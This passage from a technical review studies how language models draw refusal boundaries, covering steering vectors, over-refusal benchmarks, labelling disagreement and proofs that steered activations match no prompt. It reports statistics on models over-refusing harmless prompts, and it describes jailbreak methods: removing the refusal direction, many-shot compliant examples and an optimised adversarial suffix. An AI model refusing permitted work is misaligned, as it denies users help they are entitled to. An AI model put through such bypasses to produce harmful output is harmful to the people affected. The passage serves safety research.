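| Unqualified professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

*Percentage of harmful prompts refused / percentage of harmless prompts refused, for Gemma-2-9B.*

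Refusal of harmful prompts is already near its ceiling at strength 10, so higher strengths mostly add over-refusal. At strength 100 the model refuses nearly all prompts, harmful or harmless. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single shared control knob, because all of them show this trade-off. But over-refusal rises at different rates along them, and at strength 30 it ranges from 38 to 82 per cent across the 11 directions. It rises steeply along most of the safety directions, and later along those for incomplete or unanswerable requests. A strength that produces an even split between refusal and compliance along one direction may therefore produce hardly any refusals, or almost only refusals, along another.

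The start of these curves is less reliable. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group, yet at strength 10 the steered model refuses only 20 to 29 per cent of the harmless prompts. Steering towards refusal should not make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts, and Joad and colleagues do not explain the drop. For Llama, the refusal rates in their table start at 44 per cent for harmful prompts and 26 per cent for harmless ones, although the text gives 50 per cent for both.

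These are also rates over groups of prompts. An over-refusal rate of 50 per cent could mean that the model refuses each harmless prompt in some replies and answers it in others, or that it always refuses half of the prompts and never refuses the rest. Only the first would produce borderline cases, and telling the two apart requires several replies to each prompt at each steering strength.

### The belief-dynamics model

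*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for the curve. It treats the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a particular personality, and steering as changing the belief the model starts with, before any evidence from the prompt. The formula uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when p is one half, positive above that and negative below.

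The argument starts from the assumption that a logistic classifier could read the concept off the activation. The log-odds are then w·h + b, and steering changes them to:

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

Each unit of steering strength adds the same amount, w·v, to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. The algebra is the same as for a probe, but the claim is now about the model's own behaviour, so it needs to be tested experimentally. Examples in the prompt also add to the log-odds, though each adds less than the one before. Converting log-odds back to probabilities gives an S-curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at a probability of one half.

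In a hypothetical example, a model refuses one request 5 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and each unit of steering strength adds 1.5 to the log-odds of refusal.

| Strength | Log-odds, first request | Refusal rate, first request | Refusal rate, second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% | 60% |
| 1 | −1.44 | 19% | 87% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 51% | 97% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 83% | 99% |

At a strength of 2, the model refuses the first request about half the time and the second almost every time. The refusal rate for the first request is between 40 and 60 per cent only at strengths from about 1.7 to 2.2. A fixed strength, or a fixed mixing weight of one half, would give a rate outside that range for most prompts. Creating borderline cases would require finding the right strength for each prompt. The formula shortens this search, because two measured refusal rates are enough to estimate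 the strength at which the model refuses half the time.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model mainly on yes-or-no questions about personality, not on refusals. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say a given statement, and measured how often its answer matched a target persona, such as a psychopathic or nihilistic one. They varied the steering strength and put 0 to 128 example answers in the prompt. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 on combinations they had held out from the fitting. Results were similar for two other language models of about that size and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

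These results strongly support the formula on these tasks, but the fit used averages over many questions, so a single question may follow a different curve. The answers were also single words whose probabilities could be read directly, whereas a refusal can take many forms and can begin partway through a reply.

The pattern also breaks down at large strengths. It held between −3 and 3 for some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond that, the probability of a matching answer drifted back towards one half, even when the prompt contained many examples of the persona. A researcher who looks only for points with a probability of one half would therefore collect both true boundary cases, where the model has roughly equal reason to give either answer, and cases where extreme steering has disrupted its behaviour. Checking nearby strengths can distinguish them, since the probability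 should rise steadily through one half at a true boundary.

The over-refusal figures from Joad and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula on refusals. Along the direction built from questions with no determinable answer, the log-odds of over-refusal are −1.27, −0.41, 0.90 and 2.20 at strengths 10, 30, 60 and 100. This is close to a straight line, with a rise of about 0.04 per unit up to 60 and 0.03 afterwards. Along the direction built from incomplete requests, the log-odds rise less evenly, by 0.04 per unit at first, then 0.01, then 0.05. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so sampling error explains some of this unevenness but probably not all of it. A group of prompts with different starting points may not follow a single S-curve even if each prompt does, so this check can't establish whether the formula holds for individual refusals.

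### When refusal has several axes

Harmful requests in the usual datasets differ from harmless ones in two ways, because they are harmful and because the model refuses them. The refusal direction combines the two differences. Joad and colleagues sorted prompts into four groups that separate them, and the averages of those groups satisfy:

(harmful, refused) − (harmless, answered) = [(harmful, refused) − (harmful, answered)] + [(harmful, answered) − (harmless, answered)]

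The first bracket holds harm constant and varies the model's response, and the second does the reverse. On Gemma, the first bracket's average cosine similarity with the whole difference is 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) argues for this separation. According to Joad and colleagues' summary of it, directions related to harm may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's own text, before the positions that Arditi and colleagues used.

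When harm and refusal are separate axes, a point halfway between two requests can be borderline on one axis but not the other. For example, with invented scores from 0 to 1 for harm and then refusal, a request for a sonnet is at (0, 0), a request for a gas recipe is at (1, 1), and a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses is at (0, 1). The midpoint between the sonnet and the recipe is (0.5, 0.5), which is intermediate on both axes. The midpoint between the wrongly refused question and the recipe is (0.5, 1), which is borderline for harm but at the maximum for refusal. A probe for harm might put that point on its boundary even though the model would refuse every time.

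Harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses (over-refusals) matter here because better training near the boundary is supposed to fix them. Joad and colleagues computed the direction from harmless prompts that Gemma answers to harmless prompts that it refuses. Its cosine similarity with the main refusal direction was only about 0.10. Pushing an ordinary harmless prompt along the main direction therefore produces a refusal but hardly moves the activation towards those of real over-refusals. The over-refusal direction is somewhat noisy, since repeated estimates of it agree with each other at 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the main direction, but that much noise would lower a high similarity only a little. With a main direction computed from XSTest instead, the similarity was 0.39, which is still far from alignment.

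Models also refuse for different reasons. The 11 directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Those for crime and hate speech are close, at 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests are nearly at right angles, at 0.13. Joad and colleagues found that the direction affects the reason given when they steered Gemma on harmful prompts that it already refused. Along the general safety direction, all 25 refusals were on grounds of harm or ethics. Along the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent were on the grounds that the request was unclear. In one, the model wrote that it could not understand and asked for more context. A point partway along that direction is therefore a poor substitute for a request that may or may not be harmful, even if the model refuses there half the time.

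*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, one asks for something unsafe, and each of these has a matched version that the model should answer. Across six models, the two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, much higher than the 0.30 that Joad and colleagues found between general safety and requests beyond the model's abilities. Matching the topics probably accounts for part of the gap, since it removes differences unrelated to refusal. But Son and colleagues also report the similarity at the layer where the two directions agree most, so their figures are maximums across layers.

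A similarity of 0.75 can still cause mistakes. Suppose the two directions have equal length, and a question about a fictional drug is already 0.9 of the way along the knowledge axis. Moving it 0.5 along the safety direction also moves it 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38, along the knowledge axis, to 1.28. This is beyond a typical refusal for lack of knowledge, so the model would decline the researcher's halfway case for safety because it lacks information about the drug. The same confusion affects real prompts. Most of the refusals Jordan collected for opinion questions were about lack of knowledge, not harm.

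Son and colleagues also trained probes on one type of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50. Activations moved along the knowledge-refusal direction would therefore be poor training data for a safety-refusal probe, and a safety-refusal probe may flag questions that are merely unanswerable. The data deliberately include only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended. This excludes wavering cases, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may be under-represented.

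Steering vectors that point in different directions can also have similar effects on the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made refusal vectors for two small models in three ways: by subtracting averages, by training a vector to make chosen replies more likely, and by training it to favour one reply over another. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Cheng and colleagues then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. The sets of connections overlapped by about 90 per cent, and the set found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. This overlap doesn't show whether ordinary refusals use the same connections.

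The model may therefore respond similarly to two steered points that are far apart in activation space. A probe at the layer where the researcher adds the vector may still score them differently, because its score depends on the angle between the vector and the probe's weights. If the probe is trained only on points made with one refusal vector, it may give quite different scores to points made with another, even where the model is equally likely to refuse at both.

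## Writing and selecting borderline prompts

Researchers can also get borderline cases by writing or collecting prompts near the boundary. Running a model on a prompt produces a natural activation by definition, and the prompt can go straight into a test set or training data. It is hard to find prompts close enough to the boundary and to decide which of them the model should answer.

### Contrasting prompts written by hand

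Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions for *XSTest* that share vocabulary with harmful ones, with 25 questions for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in video games, historical atrocities, or the private details of fictional characters. They also made 200 harmful counterparts through small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process (a running program) to one about killing a person.

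These contrasts resemble boundary pairs, but the two prompts share wording more than a subject. People would rarely disagree about either prompt, because Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless questions to be clearly safe. These harmless questions were hard only for models that reacted to individual words. In 2023, Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of them with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and 14 per cent without it.

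### Rewriting harmful requests

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the work:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, writes 2,000 harmful "seed" prompts in each of ten categories, such as privacy and violence.
2. The same model rewrites each seed as five new prompts between safe and harmful. Its instructions rule out fictional settings and giveaway words such as "legal".
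3. Three other models vote on whether each new prompt is harmless. If they vote against it, a model without safety training answers the prompt, and the prompt still gets in if the three judge that answer to be safe.

One seed is a question about how to break into a house. In the rewritten version, someone who has lost their keys in an emergency asks how to get into their own home.

The second step is a kind of interpolation in text. Cui and colleagues found that asking for several rewrites at once gave prompts at different distances from the seed. For a seed about killing a person, one rewrite asked about killing someone in a video game and another about making a prop knife for a play. But rewriting has no equivalent of the mixing weight, so researchers can't set the distance from the seed to a chosen value, such as 30 per cent.

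The method produced 80,000 prompts, most far from the refusal boundary of a typical model. Llama 3 70B refused 2.2 per cent and a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 refused 0.9 per cent. Cui and colleagues therefore made a smaller set, OR-Bench-Hard, from prompts that at least three of six large models had refused. Claude 3 Opus, one of the six, refused 9.0 per cent of the full set and 91.0 per cent of the hard one. Cui and colleagues warn that choosing prompts this way inflates refusal rates. Llama 3.1 70B, not among the six, refused only 3.0 per cent of the hard set.

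For some models, these prompts are well past the boundary. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.5 per cent of the hard set even at a sampling temperature of 1, which lets replies vary. Because it complied only 4.5 per cent of the time, at most about 11 per cent of the prompts can have had a refusal rate of 60 per cent or less. A set of prompts that models wrongly refuse may therefore contain few that they sometimes refuse and sometimes answer.

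### Prompts designed to provoke refusals

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets models against each other to get harder prompts. The method starts by extracting the people, places, objects and ideas mentioned in existing harmful prompts. A generator model uses these to write a prompt that looks unsafe but is harmless. A discriminator model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe and explains why, and the generator uses the explanation to write a more convincing prompt in the next round. A prompt is kept only if at least one of four test models refuses it and a final model confirms that it is harmless.

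This produced 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, including about 1,100 test prompts that human annotators had checked. In 2025, eight models refused an average of 41 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 12 per cent of XSTest and 6 per cent of a sample from the full OR-Bench set. Two of the eight, Command R+ and a version of Mistral 7B, were the same as, or closely related to, models used in the filter. They had two of the lowest refusal rates, at 20 and 18 per cent, so the filter did not simply select prompts that those models got wrong.

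Some test prompts are borderline for people too. One asks which common household liquids resemble regulated substances and could confuse security scanners at checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues count it as harmless, but many readers would want to know who was asking.

### The same test sets in 2026

Jordan ran all three sets on six models in August 2026, with one reply per prompt.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
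|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

*Percentage of prompts that the model itself refused.*

XSTest is close to saturation. A refusal rate of 0.4 per cent is one refusal in 250 prompts, so the set can no longer show much about where these models start refusing. FalseReject still separates them, with refusal rates from 15.2 to 45.2 per cent.

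The table leaves out prompts that an outside classifier stopped. For Opus 5, the classifier stopped another 17.4 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard, which is 73.7 per cent of the over-refusals that a user would see there. On FalseReject its share is about 45 per cent. Anyone who used OR-Bench-Hard to locate Opus 5's refusal boundary without separating the classifier's blocks from the model's own refusals would mostly be measuring the classifier's boundary.

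A single refusal doesn't show that a model wavers on a prompt either. Of the refused prompts that Jordan sent again, between 1.9 and 15.0 per cent got mixed replies, depending on the model. A more permissive count raises every model's share, to between 21.8 and 34.5 per cent.

### Choosing prompts by their activations

OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject find difficult prompts by having models reply to every candidate and then judging the replies. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, propose a cheaper test that reads a candidate's activation instead. Their method, RASS (Representation-Aware Safety Sampling), works as follows:

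1. Mixtral 8x7B writes 2,000 harmful seeds for each combination of 12 categories and seven languages.
2. It rewrites each seed as five prompts that should look harmful but be harmless.
3. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o act as moderators and remove prompts that are still harmful.
4. Six models reply to the remaining prompts. They are three sizes of Llama 2 and three of DeepSeek-R1. Prompts that enough of the six refuse become "over-refused anchors", and Pan and colleagues use 120 per language. A matching set of harmful anchors comes from the seeds.
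5. The target model, whose boundary is of interest, reads both sets of anchors. Principal component analysis (PCA) then replaces each long activation with a short list of coordinates, along the directions in which the activations vary most.
6. Subtracting the average harmful anchor from the average over-refused anchor gives a vector v.
7. The target model reads every other candidate once, and RASS ranks the candidates by how closely their direction from the average harmful anchor matches v. The top 100 in each category and language go into the test set.

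If x is a candidate's position after PCA and m is the average harmful anchor, the score in the last step is:

score = (x − m)·v / (|x − m| |v|)

This is the cosine similarity between v and the line from m to the candidate.

Pan and colleagues call v a steering vector, but they never add it to an activation. It also differs from the refusal direction, which runs between the harmless and harmful averages. RASS uses the geometry of activations only to choose among existing prompts. Every activation it scores is reachable because the model produced it from a prompt. The labels come from moderators who read the text, rather than from a mixing formula. But RASS can only find borderline cases that Mixtral wrote.

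The score also ignores distance. Suppose the average harmful anchor is at (0, 0) and the average over-refused anchor is at (4, 0). A candidate at (2, 0.5), about halfway between them, scores 0.970. A candidate at (8, 1), twice as far out as the over-refused anchors, scores higher, at 0.992. If the ordinary harmless prompts lie further out in the same direction, RASS could rank one of them above a prompt at the boundary. The quantity t(h) from affine steering, which measures how far along a line an activation is, would distinguish the two candidates.

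RASS also assumes that a straight direction can separate the groups. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, along with the need for access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Opus 5.

### How well the selection works

The resulting test set, MORBENCH, has 8,400 prompts. Pan and colleagues compare refusal rates on its English prompts with those on the moderated pool that RASS selects from.

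| Model | Moderated pool | MORBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.7 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.6 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5 | 4.3 |

*Percentage of harmless English prompts refused.*

The selection raises the refusal rate tenfold for Llama 2 7B but adds only about five refusals per 1,200 prompts for DeepSeek-R1 8B. DeepSeek-R1 8B has fewer over-refusals to find, but this only partly explains the difference. Even at a refusal rate of 1.6 per cent, it would refuse 800 prompts in a pool of 50,000, and good selection should rank many of those near the top.

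The way Pan and colleagues built MORBENCH may explain more. They describe it as the union of sets selected for several models. But selecting 100 prompts for one model in each of the 84 combinations of category and language already gives all 8,400 prompts, so a second model could not have added any unless its set was identical. It is therefore unclear which model's activations were used to select the prompts. If they were Llama 2 7B's, its high refusal rate and the other models' low rates would be much less surprising.

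The result for Llama 2 7B is also confined to English. On MORBENCH's prompts in other languages, the model refused 16 per cent in Japanese, 8 per cent in French, 6 per cent in Chinese and 1 per cent in Italian. Pan and colleagues suggest that models draw a more cautious boundary in languages where their safety training is weaker. That could explain the gap between Japanese and Italian, but it would also lead us to expect fewer refusals in English, which makes up about 90 per cent of Llama 2's training text, and the model refused far more often in English. A simpler explanation is that most of the safety training was in English, so the over-refusals it caused are mostly in English too.

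### Training on the selected prompts

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the selected prompts are better training data than random ones. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. For each of 2,400 prompts, GPT-4o generated the preferred reply and the model being trained generated the rejected one. They trained a comparison model the same way on prompts drawn at random from the moderated pool.

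| Model and test set | No extra training | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MORBENCH | 32.6 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench-Hard | 76.5 | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MORBENCH | 25.4 | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench-Hard | 52.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

*Percentage of harmless prompts refused after training.*

The selected prompts did better in all four comparisons, but only by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. On MORBENCH, training on them lowered Llama 2's refusal rate from 32.6 to 31.8 per cent. Pan and colleagues give one figure for each condition and no measure of how much results vary between training runs. The four comparisons are also weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they test the same two pairs of trained models on two test sets.

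The choice of replies may have limited the effect. If the model being trained had already answered a prompt, the pair contrasted two answers, and the model learned little from it about when to refuse. Llama 2 would refuse only about 6 per cent of the random prompts but a third or more of the selected ones, going by the rates in the earlier table. The selected data should therefore have contained several times as many useful pairs, so an advantage of half a point looks even smaller.

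These results also cover only harmless prompts, so they would look the same if training had made the models more likely to answer any prompt, including harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues checked for this when they trained models on FalseReject. They used 200 harmful prompts and an attack that appends an optimised string of text. When they added their data, the attack's success rate fell from 51.5 to 45.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B but hardly changed for Llama 3.2 1B, going from 46.5 to 46.0 per cent.

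The models' age also matters. Llama 2 dates from July 2023 and was notorious for over-refusal even then. It refused more than a third of the prompts in XSTest, while the six models in Jordan's tests refuse almost none. Over-refusals that depend on alarming words may be easy to find by their activations, but those that remain in 2026 may be harder to find, and nobody has yet shown that RASS finds them.

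### What selection by refusal builds in

In Pan and colleagues' method, v points towards prompts that the six anchor models already refuse, so new prompts that score well will tend to resemble those prompts. A type of over-refusal that is missing from the anchors is likely to be missing from the test set too. The anchor models also come from only two families. If the consensus threshold were one half, refusals from the three Llama 2 models could have been enough to select an anchor, even with none from DeepSeek-R1.

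Models differ in which prompts they refuse. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on FalseReject, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67 per cent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77 per cent of those that Claude refused. Anchors chosen using one group of models can therefore miss many of another model's over-refusals.

These selection methods also cover only one side of the boundary. OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and RASS keep harmless prompts that models refuse, but none of them selects for harmful prompts close to the boundary that models answer. A model trained only on the harmless prompts could learn to comply more often without learning to place the boundary more accurately. Boundary pairs address this by including a prompt that the model should refuse.

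### Who decides that a prompt is harmless

Over-refusal is a mistake only if the prompt should be answered, so these test sets depend on their prompt labels. For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues decided themselves which prompts were safe and measured agreement only on the replies. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a model had complied, partly refused or fully refused for 93.8 to 98.4 per cent of replies. Zhang and colleagues' automatic judge matched the majority of nine annotators on 92.5 per cent of replies. These figures don't measure agreement on whether the model should have refused, which is much harder to reach.

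Cui and colleagues had three hired workers, one of the paper's authors and a panel of three models label the same 100 rewritten prompts as safe or toxic. All three workers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts. Cui and colleagues treated the majority of the five votes as the correct answer. They concluded that models moderate better than hired workers, because by that standard the workers were right 71 to 78 per cent of the time, the author 94 per cent and the panel 93 per cent. But the author and the panel each cast one of the five votes, so whenever they agreed, they needed only one worker to agree with them to be counted as correct.

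The workers' disagreement is also weak evidence of which prompts are borderline. If each worker had made mistakes independently, at the rates Cui and colleagues report, all three would have agreed on about 43 per cent of the prompts, which matches how often they did agree. If most prompts had been clear and a few contestable, the mistakes would have clustered on the contestable ones and the workers would have agreed more often. A sample of 100 prompts is only suggestive, but the disagreement looks more like noise spread over the whole sample. Cui and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the workers' knowledge. For instance, workers rejected a request for controversial ways to get rich quickly because they took it to be about crime, although day trading would be a fair answer.

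The models on the panel agreed with each other more often. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same label as Gemini 1.5 Pro on 83 per cent of prompts and as Llama 3 70B on 82 per cent. Cui and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus but left it out as too conservative. It called many more prompts toxic, so it agreed with Gemini on 53 per cent and with Llama on 56 per cent. Leaving it out may have been the right decision, but "safe" in OR-Bench therefore means judged safe by a panel that excluded the strictest candidate. Claude 3 Opus is counted as over-refusing in the results partly because its own judgments weren't used to label the prompts.

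Some harmful prompts also get past the panel. Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8 per cent of the accepted prompts are toxic, assuming that 10 per cent were toxic before moderation. The estimate rises to 5.3 per cent if a quarter were toxic, which is the share the majority labelled toxic in their 100-prompt test. When two experts later reviewed all 1,319 hard prompts, at least one of them flagged 38, and about nine of those seemed debatable on further review. One of the nine is a request for legal ways to bypass customs procedures, which could mean a trusted-traveller scheme or smuggling. The experts agreed on more than 97 per cent of the prompts, far more than the hired workers did, but they reviewed only prompts that had already passed moderation.

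The human check in FalseReject favours answering. Annotators were to keep a prompt only if it looked sensitive at a glance, if a blanket refusal might miss a chance to help, and if a safe partial answer with clarifications would be more useful than an unexplained refusal. Many harmful requests could meet the last two criteria, since a careful partial answer is nearly always more useful than a bare refusal. The labels therefore support some engagement with a prompt, but not necessarily a full answer. The discriminator model is similarly instructed to call ambiguous prompts safe unless there is unmistakable evidence that they aren't. As a result, prompts that people might reasonably disagree about enter the data as clear cases of over-refusal.

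A written rule can be used instead of labellers to decide which prompts are borderline. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests that keep the task the same and change the target protein. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses one from an organism that requires the second-highest level of laboratory containment or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens. The "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under stricter controls. In one set, the three requests are to design a molecule that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin, respectively.

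Anyone who applies this rule will get the same labels. But the rule classifies the organism rather than the help an answer would give, and a molecule that binds to a tuberculosis protein might be the start of a treatment. A borderline label also doesn't mean that a model will sometimes answer and sometimes refuse. Across all three versions, the refusal rates of 19 models on the same requests ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

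## Whether any prompt produces an interpolated activation

An activation made by mixing or steering does not come directly from a written prompt, and there may be no prompt that would produce it. A short counting argument shows that, for almost all interpolated points, no such prompt exists.

### Counting prompts and points

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The set of prompts is therefore countable, which means that one could in principle list them all, starting with those of one token, then those of two, and so on. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation per token, so the set of activations that prompts can produce is also countable.

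Suppose h_A and h_B are two different activations. Each mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 gives a different point (1 − λ)h_A + λh_B, and there are uncountably many such weights. Each of the countably many reachable activations matches at most one of these points, so for all but countably many weights, no prompt produces the mixture. A researcher who draws λ at random from a Beta distribution, as in mixup, has zero probability of getting a reachable activation. The same argument applies to steering strengths.

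It does not settle the matter for any particular λ, though, and the exceptions could include 0.5. It also depends on prompts being made of separate tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that someone who could feed a transformer any input vectors, not just the fixed ones that stand for tokens, could produce any activation at all. Their proof starts with a single step of the residual stream, which turns x into x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales x to a standard size. Because of the rescaling, f can never add a vector longer than some limit M. To reach a target y, one needs an x that satisfies:

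x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side is always within M of y, so it maps a large enough ball of vectors into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of this kind has at least one fixed point, which is the required x. Repeating the argument for each step covers the whole network. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their result does not extend to ordinary prompts, so the gaps between reachable activations come from the tokens, not the layers.

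### Distinct prompts and distinct activations

The counting argument works only if the two endpoints differ. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one over the random initial weights, no two different prompts give the same activation at their last token.

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the usual components of a transformer are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. They construct one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving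 the two prompts the same activation. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent does not move the weights onto the set where the distance is zero.

They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. The closest pair in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.129 apart.

If every prompt has its own activations, it should be possible to recover a prompt from its activations. The SipIt algorithm does this one token at a time. The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SipIt tries vocabulary entries in the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. It needs the activations at every position, not just the last. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. If no prompt produces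 a given sequence of activations, SipIt will reach a position where no token matches.

### The theorems on steered activations

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends this method to steering. Its main theorem is that if a difference-of-averages vector, such as the refusal direction, is added at every token, then for any two distinct prompts, the probability that a steered activation from one equals a natural activation from the other is zero. This is stronger than the counting argument because it applies to a vector and strength the researcher fixes in advance.

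The steering vector is a combination of the model's activations, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. The gap between the steered and the natural activation is therefore zero for all weights or for almost none, and one choice of weights with a nonzero gap is enough to rule out the first case. When the two tokens are at different positions, i and k, Mishra and colleagues choose weights that switch off every layer and set all the token vectors to zero, so each activation is just a vector for its position. With these weights, a match at strength 1 would require every prompt in one group to be exactly k tokens long and every prompt in the other to be exactly i tokens long, which no realistic dataset satisfies. At strengths between 0 and 1, as in partial steering, no match is possible with these weights, whatever the prompt lengths.

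The construction assumes that the model adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models instead encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention step, so the proof would need a different example for them. This gap can probably be fixed, and the counting argument covers those models anyway.

The theorem covers only steering, but its method should extend to mixtures. Suppose three prompts end in different tokens. If every layer is switched off and the three token vectors are at right angles, no mixture of the first two activations can equal the third. By the theorem's method, this one setting of the model's weights is enough to show that the same holds for almost all settings. Prompts that end in the same token would need a longer construction.

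Someone could still force a match at one token by setting the steering vector to the difference between two prompts' activations there. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next token, because the difference between the two prompts' activations changes. This mismatch matters little for a probe that reads a single token, but more for a monitor that averages its scores over a whole conversation.

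### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts, using small chat models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They subtracted the refusal direction on ten harmful requests, so that the models complied, and added a vector for an "evil" persona on ten other questions, such as how to get ahead in a career quickly. They steered at full strength or more, except in a sweep of strengths on some models, and never aimed for the refusal boundary.

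SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations on all three models, but it failed at the first token every time with steered activations. Mishra and colleagues then made SipIt continue by accepting the closest token at each position. The resulting prompt was usually the original one, sometimes with a small error such as a wrong end-of-turn marker. When they ran it, the model behaved as if unsteered, for example by refusing to write a hacking program.

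The failure at the first token has limited relevance to borderline cases. No text comes before the first token, so its natural activation can take only one value per vocabulary entry, about 128,000 for a Llama 3 model. Almost any shifted activation will match none of these values. A researcher making borderline cases would more likely edit the last token of a request, which has far more possible natural activations.

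Nor is it surprising that the closest prompt was the original. If h is the natural activation, v the shift and c the activation for some other token, the squared distances from the steered point are:

to the original: |v|²

to the other token: |v|² + |h − c|² + 2v·(h − c)

The other token is closer only if v points strongly from h towards c. There is no reason to expect a refusal vector to point from "hack" towards some other particular word, so the original token is usually closer even when the shift is large. Mishra and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that steering causes unnatural shifts, but a shift towards a natural region could give the same result, because SipIt changes one token at a time and considers only prompts of the original length.

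The next experiment used longer prompts, with up to 64 harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request, since a model that has seen many such examples often complies with the next request. If examples worked like steering, the activations at the test request should have moved towards the steered ones. On Llama, the test request's activations moved further away as the number of examples grew, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64 examples. On the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

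Total distance is a poor measure of whether the two methods have anything in common. Suppose steering moves an activation 5 units along v, while the examples move it 4 units along v and 8 units in other directions because the model is now reading a much longer text. Adding the examples then increases the distance to the steered point from 5 to about 8.1, even though they reproduce most of the steering. Measuring movement along v separately would have shown this. Mishra and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against the belief-dynamics model, which treats examples and steering as two ways of changing one belief. But that model predicts the probabilities of replies and does not require the activations to match.

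They also tried an automatic prompt optimiser, which mostly produced prompts that asked the model to repeat the steered reply. When they told Llama to copy out the steered reply, it did so word for word, yet its activations still differed from the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different activations. This limits their conclusion that no real prompt exhibits "steered model behavior". Their theorems support that conclusion for internal states, but it is too strong for behaviour, since prompts full of examples also got past the model's refusals. They also claim, more cautiously and correctly, that success at steering a model does not by itself show that a user could get the same result with text.

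### Exact equality and numerical precision

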